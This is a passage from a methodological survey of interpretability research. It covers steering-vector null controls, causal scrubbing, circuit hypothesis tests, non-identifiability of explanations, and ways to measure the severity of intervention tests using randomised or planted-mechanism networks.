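Random sign flips cancel most of what the pairs have in common, but they also leave a much shorter vector, which dose matching stretches out again. Suppose each of 100 pair differences has 3 units along a shared direction and 4 units along a direction peculiar to that pair, for a total length of 5. The ordinary average keeps all 3 shared units, while the peculiar parts largely cancel and leave about 0.4. After random flips, the shared parts typically leave about 0.3 units, and the peculiar parts still leave about 0.4. The resulting vector is only about 0.5 units long, so its cosine with the shared direction is typically about 0.6 in size, and can be positive or negative.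 With 400 pairs, the two parts would shrink to about 0.15 and 0.2, and the typical cosine would stay the same.

Luo and colleagues express this as a ratio,

A = rms(d_i·u) / rms(‖d_i‖),

where d_i is the difference for pair i, u is the steering vector scaled to length one, and rms is the square root of the average square. In the example, A is 3/5. In their experiment it was 0.606, and the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.577. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and set of pairs, all from two related Qwen series, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. A researcher can calculate these figures from the stored activations without running the model again.

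Because of this overlap, the sign-randomised control can't separate the claim "this direction is special" from the claim "this direction and its close neighbours are special", and the second would be good enough for most interpretations. The four draws that beat the vector are therefore poor evidence that the effect came from the procedure. If the labels had made no difference, there would have been a 98.4% chance of at least five draws beating it, so the result counts against that rival explanation almost as strongly as Luo and colleagues demanded. They still kept the negative verdict because they had fixed the threshold before seeing the data.

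The problem is likely to be worst where steering works best. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering succeeds more often when the differences for individual pairs point the same way as their average. Such pairs also have a high A, so their sign-randomised vectors will often closely match the original.

Pooling all 960 null directions also shows how the effect grows with similarity to the steering vector at the same dose.

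| Cosine with the steering vector | Share of its effect |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the original steering direction had nearly three quarters of its effect, and their average effect was well above the 95th percentile for random directions. Two such directions can be at right angles to each other, so several very different vectors could each outperform the random control and be published as the model's direction for the behaviour. Luo and colleagues calculated this profile only after seeing the results, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model. If similar profiles are found elsewhere, even a large margin over random directions would do little to identify a particular direction.

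### A broader comparison with fewer draws

Raj tested CAA vectors more widely, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. He chose each layer and strength on one set of data, limiting how much the model's performance on standard benchmarks could fall, and then tested these choices unchanged on new data. This avoids reporting only the best of many attempts on the same questions. The 109 resulting steering settings raised the intended answer's share of the probability by an average of 12.4 percentage points.

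In each of 109 settings, Raj compared the steering vector with 20 random directions of equal length, 20 random directions with a dose matched on prompts about the other behaviours, and 20 directions made with shuffled labels (the same coin-toss procedure as Luo and colleagues' sign-randomised family). The steering vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length directions in 105 settings, of the dose-matched directions in 92, and of the label-shuffled directions in 79.

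All three kinds of null had average effects near zero. For shuffled labels, this is weak evidence because about half of the shuffled vectors point with the original and half against it, so even strong effects would cancel in the average. The percentiles are more informative. The original vectors did worst against the shuffled-label percentile, as expected if some shuffled vectors resembled the original, and in Llama 3.1 they exceeded it in only 53% of settings.

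These results are not necessarily more favourable to steering than Luo and colleagues' failed comparison, because 20 draws make a much less demanding test. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, 4 of 320 shuffled directions (1.25%) beat the vector. At that rate, a sample of 20 would contain no better direction about 78% of the time, so a vector that failed the stricter test would usually pass this one. Raj accordingly treats the percentiles as descriptive and not as significance tests. His evidence is stronger in its breadth, because the advantage over random directions appeared in nearly every setting, whereas Luo and colleagues' main comparison covers one.

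Vectors that passed these controls on two-choice questions did not always steer free text as intended. Raj had the models write their own answers to 24 prompts per behaviour, and another language model rated the answers. Steering towards and away from sycophancy moved the ratings in the intended directions. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the rating, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. Raj did not check the ratings against human ones, but a vector that increases hallucination in both directions is probably disturbing the model's writing in a general way.

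### What shuffled labels cannot rule out

Shuffling the labels removes both the intended property and anything that always accompanies it from the vector. If every sycophantic answer in the construction pairs were longer, the original vector might encode length, and the shuffled vectors would lose both properties. The original would then outperform them whichever property was responsible, so the control has no severity against the length explanation. The order of the answers never varied in Luo and colleagues' construction examples, so their data can't show whether order affected the vector.

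*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier analyses in which the dataset used to build a steering vector often explained the vector's success better than the model did. Shuffled labels are still a useful null because, unlike random directions, shuffled-label vectors go through the same construction procedure as the original vector. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which studies models' explanations of their own answers, combines both kinds of null for this reason.

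A consistent difference between pairs could also lead a researcher to give a working vector the wrong name. For example, in a follow-up by Luo and colleagues, three of the four combinations of vector and score made models side less with users, whether those users were right or wrong.

### Words or meanings?

A vector that merely makes "A" more likely may pass every comparison described so far, because few null directions will increase the probability of "A" as much. To test for this, the researcher has to change which words express the behaviour.

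*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) varies the labels of multiple-choice answers to test whether steering affects the letters or their meanings. Relative to five random vectors of equal length, the average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original labels, 4.71 with opaque labels, 5.49 with direct answers and zero with reversed labels. Reversing the labels should have reversed the effect of a vector that affected only the letters, and should not have changed the effect of one that affected only the meanings. The average of zero suggests a mixture of the two, although opposite effects in individual cases could also have cancelled out. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* describes a similar mixture. After the experimenters changed which label stood for which answer, the unedited models used the new labels correctly, but part of the steering effect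 stayed with the old label.

In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from using external tools unnecessarily. They took a steering vector from the headings that began each step of the models' answers, such as "Reasoning" or "Code", so the vector might only have suppressed the word "Code". In Llama-3.1-8B, however, it still removed 63.9% of tool calls on mathematics questions when the model had to request tools in a format without headings, and 70.3% when the heading had a neutral name. Suppressing that word alone therefore can't explain the effect. But a vector built from the format without headings removed only 15.5% of calls when the model used headings, so the effect depends on format.

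### Special for the behaviour, but used?

Suppose a vector changes a behaviour more than random, subspace and label-shuffled directions do at the same dose, has the opposite effect when its sign is flipped, and works however the answer is worded. Few unrelated directions could do all this, so the vector's direction has a special effect on the behaviour. But these tests only compare edited runs with each other, so they don't measure what the direction does in an unedited run.

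A dormant pathway can produce the whole pattern. Suppose the state's coordinate along the vector stays between −1 and 1 on ordinary text. One later unit pushes the model towards agreement when the coordinate rises above 3, and another pushes it towards disagreement when the coordinate falls below −3, so neither responds in ordinary runs. A push of length 5 along the vector activates the first unit, and the reversed push activates the second. A random push of the same length, with a cosine of 0.014 to the vector, changes the coordinate by only 0.07 and would have to be at least about 30 times longer to activate either unit. A shuffled vector with a cosine of 0.9 changes the coordinate by 4.5 and does activate one of them, so the effect would grow with similarity, as it did for Luo and colleagues. All these controls would favour the researcher's vector even though the model never uses it on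 ordinary text, so they have practically no severity against this rival.

This worry applies to Jung and colleagues' experiment, where steering OLMo had a clear effect in both directions only at 16 and 32 times the coordinate's ordinary standard deviation. At one and two times, where the edited states would have been closest to ordinary ones, the changes were at most 2.4 percentage points and not distinguishable from zero. With 100 stories per condition, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points, so the coordinate may still have some role in ordinary writing. Jung and colleagues say that their intervention does not establish such a role, and Raj similarly warns that specificity does not make a direction the model's unique representation of a behaviour.

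*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under some practical assumptions, prompts can produce almost none of the states that steering produces. But as with patches, a result isn't misleading just because the state falls outside the ordinary set. Prompts are finite strings of words, so they can produce only a countable set of states, and even a tiny, harmless edit would almost certainly produce a state outside that set.

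To test whether a model ordinarily uses a direction, researchers have to examine ordinary activations or remove the direction instead of adding to it. Chen and colleagues tried both, and the results are hard to reconcile. Removing the component of the state along their tool-suppressing vector increased tool calls in all five of their models, as expected if that component normally suppresses tool use. For mathematics questions in Llama-3.1-70B, calls rose from 3.53 to 4.31 per question, but accuracy fell from 67.5% to 60.5%, so general damage may have contributed. In that model, however, the ordinary states at tool-using steps were nearly at right angles to the vector, so there was very little to remove. A probe could distinguish "Code" headings from "Reasoning" headings almost perfectly along a different direction, yet steering along that direction left 1.235 tool calls per question, compared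 with 0.235 for the original vector. The direction that best controlled tool use was therefore different from the one that best predicted the model's choice, and Chen and colleagues do not settle why it works.

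## Can different mechanisms pass the same tests?

Ablation, patching and steering usually test a claim about one part of a network. An interpretation of a whole circuit combines many such claims about which components take part in a behaviour, what each one computes and how they connect. It also claims that the rest of the network doesn't matter to that behaviour. Each claim could pass its own test even if the combination is wrong. For example, one head might carry the subject's number and another might promote plural verbs, although the second never uses the output of the first. Some researchers therefore test the whole interpretation at once, but more than one interpretation can pass.

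### Scrubbing away what should not matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) extends resampling ablation from single components to entire hypotheses. Any hypothesis about a circuit implies that certain activations could be swapped for others without changing the behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as possible in the same run.

Suppose a model receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is above 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the two results. Component C and the third number are irrelevant. The test has six steps:

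1. Draw the model as a graph of components and the hypothesis as a smaller graph, and state which component carries out each step of the hypothesis.
2. Pick an input at random, such as (5, 6, 7), and start from the output.
3. Replace the activation of each component that has a role with its activation on another input for which the hypothesis gives it the same value. A's activation on (8, 0, 4) is allowed, because 5 and 8 are both above 3. B's is not, because 6 is above 3 and 0 isn't.
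4. Replace everything that has no role, such as C's activation, with its value on a random input.
5. Do the same for whatever feeds into each component, drawing new inputs each time, until the replacements reach the start of the network.
6. Repeat from many starting inputs, and compare the scrubbed model's average loss (a measure of its errors) with the intact model's.

The usual score is the share of performance that survives,

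(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_intact),

where L_shuffled is the loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. A score of 100% means that scrubbing did no harm on average.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The basic hypothesis was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output, with two checking that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checking that the nesting depth never falls below zero. When the researchers added an account of where the first two heads get their information, the hypothesis recovered 88% of performance. With a similar account for the third head instead, it recovered 84%, and with both, 72%. In the most detailed version, a single run could combine activations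 from up to 51 strings.

They also tested the standard account of induction heads, the heads that continue a repeated phrase, in a two-layer model, and it recovered only 35%. After they let information flow along more routes, for instance by letting a head compare three successive words instead of one, the account recovered 86%.

The rise from 35% to 86% is weaker support than it looks, because each extra route rules out some replacements and so gives the revised hypothesis fewer ways to fail. A hypothesis in which every detail of every component mattered would allow no replacements and would score 100% on any model, so it would not have been severely tested. The 35% score is more informative because it showed that a simple, widely held account was incomplete. One of the method's developers later commented that, in their personal view, its core contribution was negative results, and that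 they were confused about how to interpret the scores.

### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* examines the method on small programs built so that the correct hypothesis is known. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the experimenters tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The correct order had a loss of zero, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers, and the loss grew as more of the order was wrong, so scrubbing measured error well in this case.

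Scrubbing failed on another program, which received three digits and a fourth number that was either 1 or −1. The correct answer was the sum of all four, but the program's answer was always 2 too high. The experimenters tested the false hypothesis that the program ignores the fourth number, so scrubbing replaced that number with a random value.

| Fourth number | Replaced with | Error after scrubbing |
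|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |

The four cases are equally common, so the average error is still 2, compared with 6 for shuffled answers. The false hypothesis scores 100% because the replacement corrects some errors and doubles others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* calls this cancellation and recommends looking at individual inputs, half of which would have revealed the problem here. Squaring the errors would also have exposed it, since the average would have risen from 4 to 6. Cancellation is most likely when the model performs badly, because a replacement can't reduce the error of a model that makes none.

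Redwood Research describes a related failure. A model may rely on a rule of thumb and use a second circuit to suppress the rule where it doesn't apply. If researchers test only inputs on which the rule works, the second circuit only worsens the model's performance, so a hypothesis that omits it can score well despite missing part of the mechanism. GPT-2 small contains heads of this kind, which lower the score of the correct name in the indirect-object task.

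Checking every input would not distinguish between procedures that compute the same function. Suppose a researcher claims only that some component sorts a list. Quicksort and mergesort give the same result for every list, so the claim allows the same replacements whichever one the component uses. Unlike the claim about the fourth number, this claim is true, but it does not support quicksort over mergesort. To decide between the two, the researcher would have to specify the intermediate steps in the hypothesis and which components carry them out.

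Two hypotheses can also be equivalent on the chosen data but differ on other data. With prompts such as "The key" and "The keys", scrubbing can't tell whether the model uses the number of the subject or of the nearest noun, because they are the same word.

### Better than a random circuit

A researcher also needs to know what scores other parts of the network would get. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested six circuits from earlier work. Two were hard-coded into small transformers, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models: the indirect-object circuit, an induction circuit, a circuit that predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions, and a "greater-than" circuit. The last makes GPT-2 small complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

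Each circuit faced three strict tests:

- *Equivalence:* the circuit alone should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse.
- *Independence:* once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- *Minimality:* removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

The hard-coded circuits did well, which is a positive control. The induction circuit passed the tests of independence and minimality, and the documentation circuit passed only minimality. The other two, the greater-than and indirect-object circuits, passed none of the tests. Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the greater-than circuit's connections and about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's, and each circuit still matched the model as well as before.

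These failures are better evidence than the passes. In the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes if the researchers find no statistically significant discrepancy. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests would miss a real discrepancy, so we don't know how severe they were.

They also compared each published circuit with 100 random ones, made by joining random paths from input to output. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits 90% as large as the model. For the other two circuits, this held against random circuits 30% as large as the model. The published circuits are clearly not arbitrary subsets of the network, but 100 random draws would probably miss a rival circuit that a researcher could find only by searching for it. How often random circuits matched the model is more relevant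 to such rivals. If the published circuit is the only one that works, a random circuit should match the model only when it contains the published one. The observed frequencies were roughly what this predicts, with a closer fit for the induction circuit than for the documentation circuit.

When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a slightly altered prompt, removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros. A large loss after removal is therefore not enough to show that a circuit is the right one.

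A larger intervention does not always make a better test. Suppose a network's output is tanh(1.1u), where u is the activation of one unit and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Two proposed circuits give tanh(u) and tanh(2u). Both match the sign of the network's output on every input. Setting u to 0.5 gives 0.50 for the network, 0.46 for the first circuit and 0.76 for the second, which favours the first. Setting u to 10 gives 1.00 for all three, so the larger edit has no severity against the second circuit.

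### Counting the explanations that fit

In a very small network, researchers can list every rival explanation instead of sampling them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched one network, which had two hidden layers of three units each, in two ways.

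They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The second search started from two algorithms for XOR, which can be computed, for instance, as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues used the interchange test from DAS to look for groups of units whose activations they could swap between inputs with exactly the effects that an algorithm predicts. They found 159 ways to match the network to an algorithm with a perfect score, including matches to both algorithms.

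Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one match in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

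These totals probably overstate the number of truly different mechanisms. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection, and the first search didn't test the effect of removing a circuit. The finding that two different algorithms passed every interchange test in the same network is harder to dismiss. But a function with only four basic inputs offers few chances to tell algorithms apart, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different. They still found 3,209 circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

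### Why more data may not help

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why explanations may disagree. One is estimation error, where the researcher has too few prompts or training runs and the results would stabilize with more. The other is non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well no matter how much data of the same kind she collects. Overdetermination, as in the hydra effect, is one source of non-identifiability.

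In a simple example, a network receives x, which is either 0 or 1. Two hidden units each copy x, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. One researcher claims that only the first unit matters, and another claims that only the second does. The table shows what happens when x is 1.

| Edit | "Only the first matters" predicts | "Only the second matters" predicts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
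| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| second unit set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| first unit set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each researcher can delete the other's unit, find that the network still works, and report that her own unit is sufficient. Their tests cover both possible inputs, so repeating them would change nothing. But if either researcher zeroes her own unit, the output stays at 1 and her claim fails. Causal scrubbing would also reject both claims. If the supposedly irrelevant unit takes its value from a random input, the output is wrong whenever x is 0 and the random input is 1, which is a quarter of the time.

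*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more varied and better-targeted interventions for overdetermination. For underspecification, where the set of allowed explanations is so broad that many of them fit the data, it recommends restricting the set, for example by limiting how complicated an explanation may be.

### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

The choice of restriction can determine the result. DAS, a method based on the theory of causal abstraction, searches for a variable in a linear subspace. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. An alignment map specifies which parts of the network's state correspond to which of the algorithm's variables, and the theory doesn't require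 this map to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible output.
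- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since every input has its own state, the map can behave like an enormous lookup table. When a patch combines coordinates from two inputs, the map can turn the combination into a state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

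Their experiments address part of that gap. They used Pythia models on the indirect-object task, with an algorithm whose one variable is the order of the two names. Their flexible map was a neural network of up to eight layers. On held-out examples, the patched models gave the algorithm's answer 100% of the time, even when their weights were random and they could not do the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover models with random weights. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model.

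An interchange test with the eight-layer map therefore has almost no severity against the rival explanation that the model has not learned the task. The linear test is far more severe, but it can miss variables that a model encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be, which is the dilemma their title refers to.

The choice of map affects the interpretation of a smaller experiment, in which a network compared two pairs of vectors and output whether both pairs matched or both differed. Linear maps could find the variable "the first pair matches" in the early layers but did much worse in the third layer. Flexible maps found it almost perfectly in all three. The third layer either lacks the variable or encodes it in a form that a linear map can't find.

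### Blaming an assumption

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described this kind of problem in the early twentieth century. He argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because every prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as how the instruments work. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. When the linear map does badly in the third layer, a researcher can keep the hypothesis that the variable is there by giving up the assumption that its encoding is linear. Someone whose hypothesis recovers only 72% under causal scrubbing could likewise blame the strange combinations of activations that scrubbing creates.

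A successful prediction can also support a rival explanation that nobody has thought of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when the evidence equally supported one that nobody had yet conceived. He concluded that present scientists are probably in the same position. In interpretability, for example, Wang and colleagues expected GPT-2 small to fail without its name mover heads, and discovered the backup heads only when it didn't. Méloux and colleagues could list every rival in their first search only because the network was tiny and they allowed only logic gates.

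Mayo answers both problems by dividing large questions into small ones, each about a specific error. In her view, we should blame an assumption for a failed prediction only if separate evidence counts against it. One of the telescopes used at the 1919 eclipse gave a deflection close to Newton's value, and astronomers blamed the sun's heating of a mirror. Mayo defends their decision because the star images were blurred, which was a sign of trouble with the instrument whichever theory of gravity was right.

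By this standard, the flexible map's success is a poor reason to attribute the third-layer result to linearity. Sutter and colleagues fitted their most flexible map to an untrained version of the same network and still reached more than 80% accuracy, so much of the map's success doesn't depend on what the network learned. They handled another failure better. Even the flexible map reached only about 50% accuracy for an algorithm that copies the first vector. They suspected that the map was too small, and their further experiments suggested that the network's states did contain the vector.

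The same approach helps with rivals that nobody has thought of yet, because a small claim can be false in fewer ways. In the program with the faulty sum, changing the fourth number from 1 to −1 changes the output by 2. This refutes the claim that the program ignores that number, whatever anyone later discovers about the program. In the network with two copying units, we can be equally sure that either unit is enough. Asking separate questions settles both cases, although the average score was misleading in the first and the test of sufficiency was misleading in the second.

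Severe testing can't settle which algorithm a network uses to compute XOR when two algorithms pass every interchange test. The researcher can be confident about the effect of each swap, but those effects don't identify a single algorithm. Mayo would correctly say that neither algorithm has passed a severe test against the other, but that doesn't tell the researcher how the network works. Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives also remains in a milder form, because someone has to think of an error before testing for it.

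### Is prediction and control enough?

Pragmatists doubt there must be a single correct explanation. They judge an explanation by what it lets people predict and control. Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but yield the same predictions. They also see pragmatism in Wu and colleagues' defence of DAS, since a direction can be useful for predicting and changing the output even if the network doesn't normally use it.

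*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view but asks researchers to state which questions the explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to score errors. Once these are fixed, it is a matter of fact which explanations do best and whether there is only one. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them. Dropping some of the questions can't break a tie, because every explanation that answered the full set still answers those that remain.

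The earlier cases show why these choices matter. Someone who only needs a sorted list doesn't need to know whether a component uses quicksort or mergesort. In the network with two copying units, each claim that a single unit is responsible predicts every ordinary output. But an engineer who trusted one of these claims and deleted that unit would fail to switch the behaviour off, so her stated range has to include deletions. The method of scoring matters too, because the claim that the faulty program ignores its fourth number predicts the average error under scrubbing exactly but gets half of the individual cases wrong.

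The random Pythia models are a harder case because, with the eight-layer map, an experimenter can make an untrained model produce whichever of the two names the algorithm requires. If control under patching were enough, the algorithm would be an excellent interpretation of that model. A pragmatist can reject it by including ordinary runs in the range, since the algorithm predicts the correct name and the untrained model doesn't produce it. That reply doesn't work for a network that already solves the task, which is the case the theorem covers. The pragmatist would then have to try the map on new kinds of input, where something resembling a lookup table would probably fail.

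Pragmatism therefore changes what a researcher should claim, but she still needs severe tests, because a claim like "This circuit predicts the effect of edits on prompts of this kind" can be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that even a benchmark of usefulness can give false positives if it has no null to compare with. The range of prompts tested matters most when people want reassurance about a model's behaviour in new situations. Mechanisms that agree on every test input may behave very differently elsewhere, so, as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out, an interpretation gives no more reassurance than the worst mechanism it fails to rule out. Testing a refusal circuit only on plainly worded requests, for example, gives little reason to expect refusals when users disguise what they are asking for.

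## How can the severity of an intervention test be measured?

Severity is the probability that a test gives a failing result when a rival explanation is true. A researcher can estimate it by running the test on cases where the rival is true and counting how many pass. If 3 of 50 pass, the estimated false-pass rate is 0.06 and the estimated severity against that rival is 0.94. Laboratories check blood tests in the same way, by trying them on people known to be healthy. They also try them on people known to be ill, because a test that never gave a positive result would have no false positives but would be useless.

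In interpretability, the healthy people correspond to null controls, which lack the claimed property, and the ill people to positive controls, which have it. The share of positive controls that pass is the test's sensitivity. Cases with known answers are hard to find, but researchers can create them by randomising a network's weights so that it contains nothing learned, training a network to contain a mechanism of their choice, or constructing null and positive controls inside the model they want to study.

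### Randomised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the neuroscientists had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a similar check for neural networks:

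1. Analyse the trained network and record a score T, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Randomise the weights and repeat the entire analysis, including any training of probes or directions. Do this B times.
3. Calculate p = (1 + the number of randomised networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

A probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones at every layer of BERT, with accuracy well above chance. But it did not do significantly better at any layer than at the same layer of 100 randomised copies. Words like "terrible" reveal a review's sentiment before the model has processed them, and random layers preserve much of that information. A probe for parts of speech did better on BERT than on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, since the comparison measures only what training added.

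Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on SAE features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model labelled each feature. It was then given texts with certain words marked and had to judge from the label whether those words were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, labels for the randomised versions scored about as well as labels for the trained one. Scores fell to chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word entered the model as new random numbers.

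These labels can still be accurate, since many features in the random networks responded to a single word, which a label could correctly name. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models but stayed simple in the random networks. A high score is therefore good evidence that a label fits a feature's activations, but not that the feature reflects anything the model learned.

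Running an intervention test on a network with random weights helps measure its severity against the rival explanation that the result comes from the input text, the architecture or the flexibility of the method, and not from training. Patching tests with Sutter and colleagues' eight-layer map and with Makelov and colleagues' learned MLP directions both succeeded on random weights, so they have almost no severity against this rival.

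A test's failure rate on random networks doesn't show how well it rules out rival explanations of a trained model. Ablating the attention head lowered the trained model's verb accuracy from 95% to 50%. A random network can't choose the right verbs even before ablation, so no ablation could lower its accuracy this much. The test would fail on every random network, and the researcher would estimate its severity at 1.00. Yet rivals such as general damage could still explain the drop in the trained model. Heap and colleagues mention a related difficulty with a standard SAE score, which measures how well a model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. The score means little for a random model, which predicts badly with or without the replacement.

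Randomising only part of a model can test a narrower rival explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment in which probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The researchers randomised the model's layers but kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer. Probes on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This figure fell to about 38% with random layers but ended clearly higher with the trained layers, so the model had learned something about location beyond what its embeddings contained.

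### Networks with a planted mechanism

Because random networks supply only null controls, researchers who want to measure sensitivity need a network that contains a known mechanism. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits of their choice. For 85 of them, they started from short programs and used a tool called Tracr, which converts a program directly into a transformer's weights. Most weights in a Tracr network are zero, so a method might do well on it for reasons that don't apply to ordinary models. They therefore trained new networks to copy the Tracr ones, with three requirements:

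- In ordinary runs, the network gives the correct answer.
- If a component has a role in the program, replacing its activations with those from another input changes the output as the program predicts.
- If a component has no role, replacing its activations doesn't change the output.

Without the third requirement, components outside the intended circuit often helped to compute the answer. The 16 networks in the main evaluation met both replacement requirements on all held-out inputs. The 86th network contains a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

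Every component in these networks is known to be inside or outside the circuit, so each one can serve as a positive or null control. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC did clearly better than subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on networks without a known circuit was much less conclusive.

Passing this test set shows that a method can recover a circuit when each step occupies a whole attention head or MLP block and the rest of the network is irrelevant. Each network performs only one task, so the test set can't show how well the method works when many concepts share the same activations.

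The training of Gupta and colleagues' networks also favours some tests. It removed the effects of swapping activations in irrelevant components, which could otherwise make a swap-based test pass wrongly. Such a test is therefore likely to have a lower false-pass rate on these networks than on ordinary models. The networks are also poorly suited to measuring severity against a dormant pathway in an irrelevant component, because training discouraged such pathways. To measure that, someone would have to take many networks, plant in each a dormant pathway like the one in Makelov and colleagues' three-number example, and count how often the test passes.

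### Three acceptance rates

Researchers can also construct controls inside the model they are studying. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) does this using three rates:

- The *null acceptance rate* is the share of null controls that pass a test. One minus this rate is the test's severity against the rival that the nulls represent.
- The *positive acceptance rate* is the share of positive controls that pass, which is the test's sensitivity.
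- The *consequence agreement rate* is the share of real candidates that pass a second, independent test, among those that passed the first. The second test checks something that should be true if the claim is.

An example from physics shows why the first two rates should be considered together. To simplify a complicated system, physicists look for a few variables whose future values can be predicted from their current values alone. A description that sets every variable to zero passes this test perfectly, since zero stays zero, but it contains no information about the system. In 24 constructed systems, the test accepted 47 of 72 null descriptions, so its severity against them was only 0.35. When descriptions also had to preserve certain measurements of the original system, the test accepted none of the 72 null descriptions and all 24 correct ones.

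The same paper measured these rates for an intervention test of the claim that a particular linear map translates one Pythia model's states into another's. The researchers changed a state in the first model, translated the change, applied it to the second model and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. The test rejected all 20 nulls, including randomly rotated maps, and accepted the genuine map for all four pairs of models.

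An earlier version of this test was faulty because it overwrote the state at every word with the same averaged vector, which pushed both models towards the same common words regardless of the map. A null control with random words scored 0.70, while the genuine map scored 0.39. Without the null control, the researchers might have mistaken this shared shift for evidence that a map was correct.

### Do SAE labels survive ablation?

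*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* applies the same approach to SAE features at two layers of Pythia-160M and two of Pythia-410M. Each feature's label was the next word (or word fragment) that occurred most disproportionately when the feature was active. A feature passed the first test if that word was then more than four times as common as usual. Each layer had four nulls: a random direction, a feature with its coordinates scrambled, a noisy copy of a feature and a feature that was almost never active. None of the 16 nulls passed.

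The second test was an ablation. The researchers took the 150 features with the strongest association at each layer, removed each feature's contribution and measured how much worse the model predicted the next word. If the label describes the feature's effect on the output, predictions should suffer more where the labelled word comes next than elsewhere. The score was

S = (loss increase at the labelled word − loss increase elsewhere) / standard error.

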